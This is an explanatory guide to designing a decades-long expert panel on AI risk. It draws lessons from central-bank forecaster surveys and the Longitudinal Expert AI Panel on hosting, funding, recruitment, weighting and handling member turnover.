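# How to design a standing expert panel that tracks expectations about AI risk for decades

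## What standing forecaster panels are and what they measure

A standing forecaster panel is a group of people who answer questions about the future at regular intervals, usually for years. The organizers replace members who leave, so a panel can outlast its original members. Each survey of the panel is called a *wave* (central banks call it a "round"). The best-known panels forecast inflation, growth and unemployment, and the oldest dates from 1946. The first continuous panel of experts on artificial intelligence (AI) began in June 2025.

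These panels measure what informed people expect at a given date. Expectations influence how much people spend, save and invest (Allayioti, Arioli and colleagues, *A look back at 25 years of the ECB SPF*), so a central bank has reason to track them even when they prove wrong. The case for tracking expectations about AI is more direct, because governments already ask experts what to expect from AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult.

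A one-off survey gives the spread of opinion on one date. If a later survey uses a fresh sample, any difference in the results may come from changed minds or merely from different people. Researchers can distinguish these with a standing panel, because it records each member's answers over time. Suppose a panel asks every year for the probability that AI causes a disaster with at least 50 deaths by 2050. One member answers 40%, 40% and 55% in three successive waves, while the panel's median falls from 45% to 38%. The member's record shows that they grew more worried between the second and third waves, which narrows the search for a cause. If most of the other continuing members also moved up, the falling median is a *composition effect*, meaning it comes from who joined and who left. Separate one-off surveys would have shown the falling median but not the rise among continuing members.

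Something close to this happened in 2019, when Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed a new sample of machine-learning researchers and also went back to people who had answered a similar survey in 2016 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). Both surveys asked when machines would match or beat human workers at all or nearly all tasks. Between the two separate samples, the year by which researchers gave this a 50% chance hardly changed, from 2058 to 2060. Among the 49 people whose answers could be matched across both surveys, it moved from 2062 to 2076. The gap between these results is weak evidence, because the 14-year shift was not statistically significant in such a small group and the new sample had answered a differently worded question. But the separate samples alone would have given no hint that individual views might be changing.

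Questioning the same people repeatedly may also help separate real updating from noise and identify which experts update well, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). But judging who updates well requires outcomes to check forecasts against, and there are few of those for AI risk.

### The central-bank panels

The oldest panel began in 1946, when Joseph Livingston, a newspaper columnist in Philadelphia, started asking business economists for their forecasts every June and December. *The Livingston Survey* (Croushore 1997) lists what the questionnaire had come to cover: output, consumer and producer prices, unemployment, interest rates, the stock market and some smaller series, mostly for the next six and twelve months. On average, about 50 people from banks, Wall Street firms, other companies and universities answered. The Federal Reserve Bank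 of Philadelphia, part of the US central bank, took over the survey when Livingston died in 1989. Academic economists ignored it for most of its first thirty years. They turned to it in the 1970s because it was the only good collection of forecasts for testing the theory of rational expectations, which holds that forecasters use all the relevant information they have.

The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started the quarterly US Survey of Professional Forecasters in the last quarter of 1968. The Philadelphia Fed rescued it in 1990 and has run it since. Staff send out the questions immediately after the government publishes the previous quarter's gross domestic product (GDP), and panelists then have just over a week to reply (Croushore and Stark 2019, *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters*). The first questionnaire asked for probabilities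 as well as single figures and covered ten economic variables, a number that had grown to 27 by 1993. The panelists forecast for a living. Of 36 respondents in one survey from that period, 13 came from Wall Street firms, eight from banks, five from consultancies, three from university research centers and seven from other companies (Croushore 1993, *Introducing*). The published data identify each forecaster by a code number instead of a name, so researchers can follow one person's answers from survey to survey.

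The Bank of England has run its Survey of External Forecasters since 1996. It asks economists outside the Bank about British inflation and growth, among other things, and reports the results every quarter.

The European Central Bank (ECB) followed with its own survey in the first quarter of 1999, just after the launch of the euro. Every January, April, July and October, it asks professional forecasters at financial and non-financial institutions in Europe for their views on euro-area inflation, growth and unemployment. They also report what they assume about oil prices, interest rates, the exchange rate and labor costs, and may explain in words why their forecasts changed. Allayioti and colleagues counted an average of 58 respondents per round over 25 years. The *active panel*, which the ECB defines as everyone who took part in at least one of the previous eight rounds, averaged 75.

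### Forecasts, horizons and resolution

A *point forecast* is a single number, such as 3.5% growth in real GDP next year. A *density forecast* spreads probability over the possible values. In Croushore's example from the US survey, the person who forecasts 3.5% might put a 50% probability on growth between 3.0% and 3.9%, 20% on each of the ranges just above and below, and 5% on each of the next ranges out. Each preset range is a *bin*. Density forecasts show when one person is nearly certain and another is close to guessing, even if both give the same point forecast.

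Questions also differ in their time horizons. A *fixed-date question* is about a set date, so its horizon shrinks with every wave. A *rolling-horizon question* is about a date that stays the same distance ahead of each wave. The ECB uses both. In the first quarter of 2024, its forecasters predicted inflation for the calendar years 2024, 2025, 2026 and 2028, and for December 2024 and December 2025, which were one and two years after the latest available data. The next round kept the same calendar years but moved the rolling months forward.

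The difference matters a good deal for risks. Suppose a panelist always believes that a certain kind of AI disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. At the end of 2026, this panelist's probability of a disaster by the end of 2050 is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%. Ten years later, if no disaster has happened, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or about 13%. On a chart, the decline would look like growing confidence. The panelist's answer to a rolling question about the next ten years would be just under 10% both times.

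*Resolution* means settling a question once the outcome is known. A forecaster who said in November 1991 that US consumer prices would rise 4.0% in 1992 had to wait until the year ended and the government published the figure, 2.9%. The error was −1.1 percentage points. *Resolution criteria* are the rules, fixed in advance, that determine what counts as the true answer.

### Surveys of expectations about AI

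The longest survey series on AI comes from AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California. Its first survey, in 2016, drew answers from 352 researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the results. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) put nearly identical questions to researchers who had published at the same two conferences. AI Impacts repeated the questions in October 2023 and expanded the survey to six publication venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 2,778 researchers responded. A fourth survey followed in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

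The surveys in this series use fairly stable wording, but each draws a new sample. The series can therefore show how opinion in the field changes, but not whether any individual changed their mind. The 2023 survey also expanded from two venues to six, which is another possible reason for any difference from 2022.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought experts together with *superforecasters*, people who had been among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Participants forecast threats to humanity, argued with one another and forecast again. They also answered narrower questions about AI. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which Hadshar published with the institute, gives median forecasts for spending on the largest AI training runs in 2024 of $35 million from the superforecasters and $60 million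 from the experts. The tournament followed the same people through several rounds of argument, but it lasted only months.

The same institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Its first three waves included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists and people who work in the AI industry or AI policy. Murphy and colleagues call LEAP the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. The institute plans monthly waves for at least three years, but the pace has been a little slower, with ten waves finished by July 7, 2026.

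LEAP still differs from central-bank panels in how often it repeats questions. The ECB asks about the same three main variables every quarter, while each LEAP wave has had a theme, such as scientific discovery, robotics or security, and its organizers planned to start repeating questions only in the second year. The first repeat came in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, when panelists rated for a second time how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06, but 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than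 one. Surveying a fresh sample the second time would have produced the averages but would not have shown these individual changes.

### How AI risk differs from inflation

AI risk here means the chance that AI systems cause serious harm, ranging from fraud to the death of a large part of humanity. Much of what central banks know about running a panel depends on features of inflation that AI risk lacks.

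A government office publishes the inflation rate on a known date, and forecasters start from the same latest figure. Some questions about AI can also be checked against official statistics. LEAP has asked about life expectancy and GDP growth under different speeds of AI progress, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes, and about the cybercrime losses that the FBI adds up each year. But no office publishes a count of the deaths that AI has caused. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. In cases like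 these, investigators could argue for years about whether AI was responsible.

Even the current value of a quantity can be uncertain. When LEAP asked experts what share of US working hours generative AI would assist in 2030, it gave them a current figure of 2% from an economics paper. A later version of that paper estimated between 1.6% and 6.6%. The median expert's forecast of 18% is nine times the 2% figure and a little over four times the midpoint of the later range.

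Long-range questions about AI risk also provide few outcomes to check forecasts against. The US survey had completed about 200 quarterly rounds by 2019, and nearly all of its short-range forecasts can now be compared with what happened. A question about harm by 2050 will have one outcome, possibly after most of the people who answered it have left the panel.

Forecasts of the gravest outcomes are hard to score because those outcomes may never happen, and some could happen only once. An inflation forecast can be compared with a measured value, whereas a forecast of catastrophe is mostly compared with years in which nothing happens. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, according to *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), where a catastrophe means an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Suppose a second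 forecaster says 3%. If no catastrophe happens by 2030, the experts will have given 99.7% to the actual outcome and the second forecaster 97%, so the result will barely help to show which estimate was better, even though they differ tenfold.

AI can also advance while a survey is open. The eighth LEAP wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. One question concerned a test by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The test measures the longest software task, in hours of human work, that models can complete at least 80% of the time. The best result was 1.5 hours when the wave opened, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which people who answered in the last days of the wave could have known about but earlier respondents could not. The Philadelphia Fed avoids this problem with GDP by scheduling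 its survey between official releases, but AI companies have no comparable release schedule.

The contrast has limits. When the ECB's panel began in 1999, the euro area was also new, and forecasters had short data series and little experience of forecasting it. Economic measures change too, as when the US survey moved from gross national product to GDP in 1992. But the economists had a statistical office that defined each measure and kept publishing it.

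### Four design problems

*Question drift* is a change over time in what a question measures, caused by new wording or by a change in the thing it refers to. The 2016 survey of AI researchers asked when unaided machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The new sample in 2019 got a version that asked about almost all economically relevant tasks, used the median paid worker as the standard, and didn't mention cost. Both questions are reasonable, but they measure different things, so a line joining their results doesn't show a trend in either one.

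*Turnover* includes entry, exit and skipped waves. It can change a panel's trend when the people leaving and the people arriving hold different views, and the groups an AI panel would recruit from can differ widely on catastrophic risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) puts the median superforecaster's estimate at about the 15th to 20th percentile of domain experts' estimates. A panel that replaced departing experts with superforecasters would probably report falling risk.

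*Density elicitation* means asking busy people for a whole probability distribution, including the small probabilities in its tails. The median LEAP expert gives a 0.08% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 if AI progress is slow. An expert with that forecast would have to enter 0% or 1% on a form that accepts only whole percentages.

*Resolution* is hardest when no outside fact can settle a question. LEAP panelists estimate the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly a system that outperforms strong professionals at almost all non-physical work. The answer therefore depends on whether the panel still exists and who is on it then.

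## Setting up the panel: host, budget and recruitment

A panel is most useful in its later years, when it has a long record of changing views and enough outcomes to compare them with. Keeping it running is therefore the first thing to plan for. Most researchers who study economic expectations now rely on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, but it stopped in 1990, after 21 years, and could easily have ended for good.

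### How the US survey ended and restarted

More than 50 forecasters answered each quarter in the survey's first years. By 1988 fewer than 20 did, according to Croushore, and its two sponsors stopped running it after the first quarter of 1990. Croushore and Stark add that both sponsors had lost interest and that Victor Zarnowitz had retired from academia. Zarnowitz, an economist at the University of Chicago, had written the survey's news releases, studied its accuracy and shown other economists how to use it.

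Dean Croushore worked at the Philadelphia Fed and had just used the survey in a research project. He contacted Zarnowitz and Herb Allison, who looked after the survey at the National Bureau of Economic Research, and both were delighted for the bank to take it on. Croushore and a colleague, Leonard Mills, had it running again before the end of the year. They filled in the one missing survey, for the second quarter of 1990, by asking forecasters for printed copies of the forecasts they had made at the time.

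The Philadelphia Fed took over the survey partly to continue its historical series on inflation expectations. It gave the survey its present name, the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and invited many new forecasters, which brought the number of respondents back into the 30s. It also fixed the dates for sending out and collecting the forms, and Croushore and Stark consider the tighter deadline the most important improvement. The bank made sure that everyone forecast the same variables and soon added forecasts for the next ten years. It kept the quarterly schedule, the probability questions and all the data back to 1968.

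An AI panel couldn't count on the same luck. The rescue happened because someone at a permanent institution knew the data and had colleagues willing to help. The missing quarter could be filled in because the panelists made forecasts for a living and had them on paper. Few AI researchers keep dated records of how likely they think a catastrophe is, so a wave that an AI panel misses is probably lost for good.

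Mills left the Federal Reserve, Croushore left in 2003, and Tom Stark continued the survey they had saved. It had become part of the bank's regular work, as the Livingston Survey did after its founder died.

### Choosing a host

Central banks have the best record of keeping expert surveys running. The Philadelphia Fed has run its survey for 36 years and the ECB has run its own for 27. ECB staff submit each round's results to the Governing Council for its monetary policy meetings, Allayioti and colleagues report, so the institution that pays for the survey also uses it. Central banks also have little to gain or lose from how dangerous AI looks. However, their remit could limit what they ask. Questions about growth and jobs fit it easily. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists and others about both, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago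 published the results as a working paper. A central bank would find it harder to justify asking about the death of a tenth of humanity.

A university will probably outlast any other kind of host. It offers good access to academic experts and is reasonably independent, provided that the department discloses any money from AI companies. The weak point is succession, because universities rarely commit to a survey themselves. The survey usually depends on one professor's grants and research assistants, and may end when that professor retires. A written commitment from the university, including a permanent staff position, would help more than a famous principal investigator.

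A grant-funded institute, such as the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, can choose awkward questions and recruit quickly. LEAP's first three waves included 20 people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia, according to Murphy and colleagues. But such an institute can lose its income when a single funder changes its priorities.

A government body, such as a statistical office or a national AI safety institute, has a public budget and direct access to ministers. But a new government can close it or give it other work. The panel could also have less access to people at AI companies, who may not want to tell a possible regulator that their employer's product has a 5% chance of causing a disaster.

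An AI company would be a poor host, even though AI companies know most about their unreleased systems and the largest could easily afford a panel. The results could affect how governments regulate the company and how investors value it, and its competitors' staff would have little reason to answer. Murphy and colleagues list among LEAP's strengths that its forecasts are free of the financial incentives that may bias industry leaders' public statements.

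No single host is strong on permanence, independence and access together, so dividing the work makes sense. An independent institute can run the survey waves while a university or central bank keeps the archive and agrees in writing to look for a new operator if the institute stops. Companies and governments can pay into a common fund without any say over the questions.

When they recruit panelists, the organizers have to prepare for a later handover to a new operator. Each panelist should consent to that operator receiving their name, contact details and past answers. The permanent partner should also hold a copy of the key that links names to code numbers. Otherwise a new operator might inherit twenty years of individual forecasts with no way of finding the people who made them.

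### What a panel costs

LEAP pays experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for completing all twelve surveys in a year, and proportionally less if they complete fewer. Members of the public get $8 per survey. If everyone counted in the first three waves completed twelve surveys a year, the payments would be as follows.

| Group | People | Rate | Cost per year |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Experts | 339 | $2,000 a year | $678,000 |
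| Superforecasters | 60 | $1,000 a year | $60,000 |
| Public | 1,400 | $8 a survey | $134,400 |
| Total | 1,799 | | $872,400 |

Actual payments to panelists are lower than the table shows, because some people skip waves and LEAP has run slightly fewer than twelve waves a year. But the table leaves out staff, software, recruitment and the prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. Salaries could easily cost as much as the panelists do.

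Open Philanthropy, a large funder, recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to create the panel. That is $535,500 a year, or about 61% of the payments in the table. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* also names a second funder, Craig Falls, and the institute has general funds to draw on, so the gap doesn't mean that LEAP is short of money. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* records two grants in February 2025, worth $10,080,000 over three years, for the institute's overall work.

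Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has closed the program behind those general grants. In February 2026, an update to its *Request for Proposals* announced that the Forecasting Fund was winding down and would probably support fewer of the latest applicants than planned. The fund became inactive on March 30, although Coefficient Giving still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI. LEAP's own grant came from the funder's program on AI risk, so the closure threatens the institute's general income more directly than the panel's. If the three years of general support began with the award, they will end in early 2028, a few months before LEAP completes its promised three years.

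As in 1990, a sponsor's priorities changed for reasons that may have had nothing to do with the panel's quality. The sensible response is to decide early on the smallest acceptable panel and work out its cost. At LEAP's rates, running all three groups quarterly instead of monthly would cut payments to $290,800 a year. An endowment that pays out 4% a year would need about $7.3 million to cover that, not counting staff. Paying 75 experts, the average size of the ECB's active panel, to answer quarterly would cost only $50,000 a year. A panel of that size with four kinds of expert would have about 19 of each, too few for fine comparisons between them but enough to keep a series going through a few years of reduced funding.

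LEAP pays generously for the time its surveys take. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and received $166.67, or roughly $227 an hour. Superforecasters took 90 minutes and earned about $56 an hour. True hourly rates are probably lower, because the software stops timing when respondents leave the page to look something up. Still, a panel that pays by the survey gets about twice as much time from each superforecaster for half the money. The reason to pay experts more is that the panel exists to record their views, and many of them could earn more doing other work.

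The conditions for payment matter as well as the amount. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel* offers academics and graduate students $200 for the first six months if they forecast the results of at least 80% of the research projects posted. LEAP would pay an expert $1,000 for completing six monthly surveys and $833 for completing five. An 80% threshold gives people a strong reason not to skip, but those who have already missed too many projects have no financial reason to come back that term. LEAP's method looks safer for a panel meant to last decades, because experts who miss a survey are still paid for the next one they complete.

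### Deciding who belongs

A *sampling frame* is the list of people from whom a survey draws its respondents. The ECB has never needed an elaborate one. It judges candidates loosely against four criteria: a specific economic and forecasting role in their organization, expertise in the euro-area economy, several years of experience or an international reputation in forecasting, and autonomy in producing forecasts. The autonomy criterion keeps the panel from counting the same forecast several times. Research institutes left the panel when they joined networks that produce a common forecast.

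People meet these criteria mostly by holding a particular job, so when a bank's chief economist retires, their successor is likely to qualify too. Hardly anyone forecasts AI risk as a job, so LEAP had to build its sampling frame from several kinds of list.

Its computer scientists came from lead authors on highly rated conference papers and from the most-cited authors in AI, with places in the most-cited group set aside for people earlier in their careers. The economists were mainly leading authors on technology and growth, plus members of a standing panel of prominent US economists. For industry, the organizers listed contributors to leading AI models and technical staff at heavily funded AI companies. For policy, they picked five researchers at random from each of 62 think tanks or think-tank programs. They also added people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people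 in AI.

When too few people enrolled, the organizers extended the lists. The counts below classify people by the list on which they first appeared.

| Expert group | First list | Extended list | Answered at least one wave | Share of extended list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
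| Total | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

It took about 4,000 names to find 280 panelists. The other 59 of LEAP's 339 experts probably came mostly from recommendations, which produced 172 more invitations. The organizers asked people to name two experts they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This is an easy way to keep members from recommending only their friends, but it works only if they name people they really disagree with.

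Industry was the hardest group to recruit. Some of its members can't answer freely even after they join, and several LEAP panelists decline particular questions because they have inside information. The Philadelphia Fed's approach to anonymity would help the others. The Fed publishes a list of recent participants but never links a forecast to a name. Croushore points out that this lets an economist report a forecast that contradicts her firm's official position. The drawback is that nobody can be credited for a good forecast or blamed for a bad one. Croushore and Stark think anonymity is still worth it, citing research in which some forecasters who answered under their own names gave extreme forecasts to attract publicity. An AI panel needs to do a little more than replace names with code numbers, because if it published each person's employer and age beside their answers, colleagues could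 probably identify some of the 20 respondents from the five leading companies.

A panel on AI risk also needs people whom LEAP's four groups may not include. For example, engineers who run power grids and hospital networks know things about infrastructure failures and cyberattacks that a highly cited machine-learning researcher may not.

### Who will count as an AI expert in twenty years

LEAP's lists depend on institutions of the mid-2020s: two machine-learning conferences, a public leaderboard on which users compare chatbots, a database of computing power used in training, and a magazine's lists for 2023 and 2024. Some of these will disappear within twenty years, and most of the companies may have merged, failed or changed what they do. Citations may also become a poor guide. If AI systems do most of the research, a long publication record will reveal less about how well its human author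 understands AI.

The panel's designers can write a rule that produces a list instead of listing names themselves. LEAP already has such a rule for leading AI companies. It takes the 20 models trained with the most computing power and identifies the organizations that made them, which gave ten companies. Anyone could apply the same rule in 2046 to find the leading companies of that year, if training compute still matters and someone still measures it. But a rule can become outdated. LEAP's rule for computer scientists searches for papers published since 2012 under a citation database's own topic labels, among them "Machine Learning for Mineral Prospectivity Mapping". A start date of 2012 makes sense in 2025, but by 2046 it would favor people who did their best-known work thirty years earlier. The rule should instead cover the most recent 12 years.

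A workable charter would define the groups by what people do: build AI systems, study how they work, study their effects on society, or deal with the harm they cause. Each group would have a measurable entry rule and a named substitute in case a data source closes. The organizers would rebuild the lists every two years. Every five years an outside committee could revise the rules, and it should publish any revision before seeing how it affects the forecasts. Between revisions, each group's share of the total weight should stay fixed. LEAP gives each of its four groups a quarter of the weight, although industry supplied 36% of the people it invited. This split is arbitrary, but it keeps the combined result from drifting when one profession grows faster than the others.

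People will also change groups. LEAP reclassifies panelists by their current employer when they enroll, so a university researcher who has moved to an AI company counts as industry. By this classification, it has 76 computer scientists, 68 economists, 76 people from industry and 119 from policy. A long-running panel should store the original and new labels with their dates, because researchers will want to know whether someone's forecast changed before or after a new job.

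### Who answers, and what weighting can repair

When only 7% of the people invited take part, the main worry is that they differ from the other 93%. LEAP's organizers can check this for traits they could find out about every invitee. Respondents had similar experience to invitees, and the top-cited computer scientists who answered were nearly as prominent as those invited, averaging 120,000 citations against 148,000. Two differences were much larger. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to direct resources toward improving the world, compared with 14% of invitees, and only 8% worked at leading AI labs, compared with 18%.

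The first figure is an upper bound on membership of the effective altruism movement, because the organizers deliberately defined ties to it broadly. They counted anyone who had received money from the movement or whose employer had, and anyone whose work focused on AI safety or catastrophic risks. The broad definition is still useful for a panel on AI risk, because people who have chosen to work on a danger probably rate it differently from those who haven't.

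LEAP adjusts for such differences by *raking*, a standard method in opinion polling. Each respondent starts with a weight of 1. The organizers raise or lower the weights until the panel matches the frame on one trait, then do the same for the next trait, and repeat the cycle until all the traits match closely.

If the panel adjusts only for ties to effective altruism, people with ties make up 28% of respondents and should make up 14%, so each gets a weight of 14/28, or 0.5. The others make up 72% and should make up 86%, so each gets 86/72, or about 1.19. If people with ties give an average probability of 40% for some AI disaster and the others give 20%, the unweighted average is 0.28 × 40 + 0.72 × 20, or 25.6%. The weighted average is 0.14 × 40 + 0.86 × 20, or 22.8%.

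With two traits, the cycle has to repeat because correcting one shifts the other. Imagine 100 respondents, of whom eight work at leading labs and four of those eight also have ties to effective altruism. The first step sets the share with ties to 14% but leaves lab employees with 6.8% of the total weight. Raising them to their proper 18% pushes the share with ties up to 15.9%. Correcting that leaves the labs at 17.7%, and further rounds close the gap. The four lab employees without ties then count for about 13 people in total. The weighted panel resembles the frame more closely, but an unusual answer from any of those four has three times the effect it had before weighting.

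Weighting the forecasts made little difference in LEAP. Murphy and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted medians for every question in the first three waves, measuring each change against the spread of individual forecasts. For experts, the typical change was zero in all three waves, and the largest was 0.38 standard deviations. Giving less weight to people with ties to effective altruism also had no meaningful effect on the combined results.

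That is reassuring about the questions in those waves, which dealt with general AI progress, science and adoption. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, where the groups may differ more. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2014 survey in which Müller and Bostrom found that experts in theoretical AI were both more likely to respond and more likely to worry about AI's negative effects, a pattern that would make experts as a whole look more worried than they are.

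Weighting also can't correct for a trait that nobody measured. Suppose half the people in a frame are worried about AI and give a disaster a 40% probability, while the other half aren't and give it 10%. The true average is 25%. If 10% of the worried people answer and only 5% of the others do, two-thirds of the respondents will be worried and their average will be 30%. If worry is unrelated to age, gender, employer and education, the organizers could match the frame perfectly on those traits and still report 30%. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the traits they use may not capture all the variation in opinion.

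A follow-up survey would give some idea of the size of this error. The organizers could choose 100 people at random from those who declined, offer each the usual payment for a full survey, and ask a single question about risk. At LEAP's expert rate, this would cost at most $16,667. Some would refuse again, but the organizers would learn more about the missing 93% from even 40 answers than from another round of weighting. The survey is worth repeating whenever the frame changes, because the people who decline in 2045 may have different reasons.

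### Comparing two expert samples

A panel can also check its recruitment against a second survey that used a different sampling frame. Karger and colleagues surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public, with no separate group for computer scientists. They drew their economists from people who publish on AI, speakers at major conferences on AI and the economy, and the faculty of the top 100 economics departments. The faculty lists should bring in more economists with no professional stake in AI than LEAP's lists do.

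The closest comparison is on the speed of AI progress by 2030. In LEAP's first wave, the average expert gave slow progress a 28% chance, and therefore moderate or rapid progress 72%. The average economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave moderate or rapid progress 61.4%. Recruitment might explain the 11-point gap, but so might other differences between the studies. The LEAP figure covers all four kinds of expert. LEAP asked which scenario its panelists would choose in 2030, whereas Karger and colleagues asked what respondents themselves expected. The two studies also described slow progress differently.

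Both studies found much more disagreement within groups than between them. In LEAP, the differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers were small and rarely statistically significant. If that holds for questions about risk, the exact share of economists on a panel matters less than which economists agree to join.

But the two samples aren't fully independent. Five people worked on both studies, Open Philanthropy funded both, and both recruited from frontier AI companies, think tanks and prominent economists. Anyone who ignores invitations of this kind is probably missing from both. For a stronger test, another organization would have to build its own sampling frame and ask its panel a few identically worded questions in the same month. A quarterly panel of 75 experts would be large enough to detect a big difference, and it could continue the series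 if the main panel lost its funding.

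## Replacing members without distorting the trend

A panel that runs for decades will lose most of its first members, and replacing them can produce a large composition effect, meaning that the panel's average forecast changes because its membership did, even if no one changed their mind. Suppose five panelists estimate the probability of some AI disaster by 2050. After the first wave, the two least worried leave, and the organizers replace them with two people who happen to be more worried.

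| Panelist | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 5% | left |
| B | 10% | left |
| C | 20% | 20% |
| D | 40% | 40% |
| E | 50% | 50% |
| F | – | 30% |
| G | – | 60% |
| Median of all who answered | 20% | 40% |
| Median of C, D and E | 40% | 40% |

The three people who answered both times gave the same answers, but a newspaper could still report that experts had become twice as worried in a single wave.

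For averages, a simple formula gives the size of the effect. If the panel stays the same size and the organizers replace a share r of its members, then:

change in average = (1 − r) × (average change among those who stay) + r × (joiners' average − leavers' average)

In the example, r is 0.4, the people who stay don't change their estimates, the joiners average 45% and the leavers averaged 7.5%. The panel's average rises by 0.4 × 37.5, or 15 points, from 25% to 40%. Real panels replace far fewer people at a time, so the effect is smaller, but it can build up. If 10% of members leave each year and their replacements' estimates are always 10 points higher, the panel's average rises by one point a year, or 10 points over a decade, with no visible break in the chart.

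A shift in the median caused by replacing members isn't always an error. If the people building AI in 2040 really are more worried than those building it today, a panel of current experts ought to show it. But the panel should report changes among continuing members alongside the overall median, or readers will assume that any movement in the median means experts changed their minds.

### How much turnover to expect

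Allayioti and colleagues report that the number of respondents to the ECB's survey has been remarkably stable, although the respondents themselves have changed a good deal. On average, 58 of the 75 active panel members respond, a participation rate of about 77%. Nobody has answered every round, and only 16 respondents have answered more than 90% of them. Without new recruits, the active panel would have shrunk to about 50 and the number of respondents to about 40.

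Some members left because they joined forecasting networks or their organizations merged, and a few asked to withdraw because they had too much work or too few staff. These reasons have little to do with what a forecaster thinks about inflation, but the departures may still have changed the panel's makeup. Financial institutions supplied about half of the respondents in the early years and now supply 60–65%. Allayioti and colleagues suggest that this is partly because research institutes left to join forecasting networks.

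Almost 450 forecasters contributed to the US survey between 1968 and early 2021, making an average of 19 forecasts each over 210 quarters (Bürgi, 2023, *How to Deal With Missing Observations in Surveys of Professional Forecasters*). From 1991 to 2014, each quarterly survey had an average of 39.3 respondents, with an average of 1.4 people joining and 1.4 leaving each time (Clements, 2021, *Do survey joiners and leavers differ from regular participants?*). At that rate, about 14% of the panel is replaced each year, and the number of newcomers equals the size of the panel after seven years.

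Many absences are temporary. Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, studied who answered the US survey's inflation question from 1995 to 1999. They classed forecasters who took part at least 75% of the time as frequent. A frequent forecaster who missed one quarter had a 41% chance of answering the next, compared with 3% for the others. It is therefore worth sending regular members a reminder after their first missed wave, but an occasional member who misses a wave has probably left.

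Panelists may also skip a wave because of current events. Clements cites research by López-Pérez suggesting that fewer forecasters answer the ECB's survey when uncertainty is higher, perhaps because forecasting then takes more work. An AI panel could have the same problem after a surprising new model or a serious accident, when its organizers would most want to know whether experts had changed their minds.

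LEAP lost people mainly at the start. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves and by another 4% between the second and third, leaving it 26% below the first wave, according to Murphy and colleagues. Retention since then looks good. The Forecasting Research Institute matched 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both the first and eighth waves. The first three waves included only 399 people from these groups, so at least 66% of those who answered the first wave also answered the eighth. LEAP's generous payments probably help.

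### Following individuals instead of the average

The standard warning about turnover comes from Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011), in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*. They documented the changing membership of the US survey and argued that a series of averages mixes changes in people's expectations with changes in who is answering. They advised researchers to study each forecaster's predictions over time or, for those who want a simpler average, to calculate it for a fixed group of people.

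Turnover would be harmless if the organizers recruited at random from a stable population of forecasters and if members' decisions to answer were unrelated to their beliefs. Clements quotes these conditions from Engelberg and colleagues, who found no evidence to justify assuming either one for the US survey. An AI panel is likely to fail both, because the population of AI experts is growing and changing, and people who are worried about AI may be more willing to take part.

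LEAP's results show how easily a change in a panel's membership could be mistaken for a change in its members' views. When its panelists first rated AI's effect on society by 2040, the superforecasters who later answered again averaged 7.50, against 7.86 for the experts. If LEAP had pooled the two groups, replacing half of the experts with superforecasters would have lowered the average by 0.18, almost as much as the experts' own average rose over the next nine months (0.20).

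The weakness of a fixed group is that it leaves out everyone who missed a wave. Clements describes a method, proposed by Engelberg and colleagues, that includes them. Researchers take everyone who answered at least one of two neighboring waves and assume that, for those who missed the other, the change in forecast falls within the range of changes among people who answered both. This gives upper and lower bounds on the change in the average forecast.

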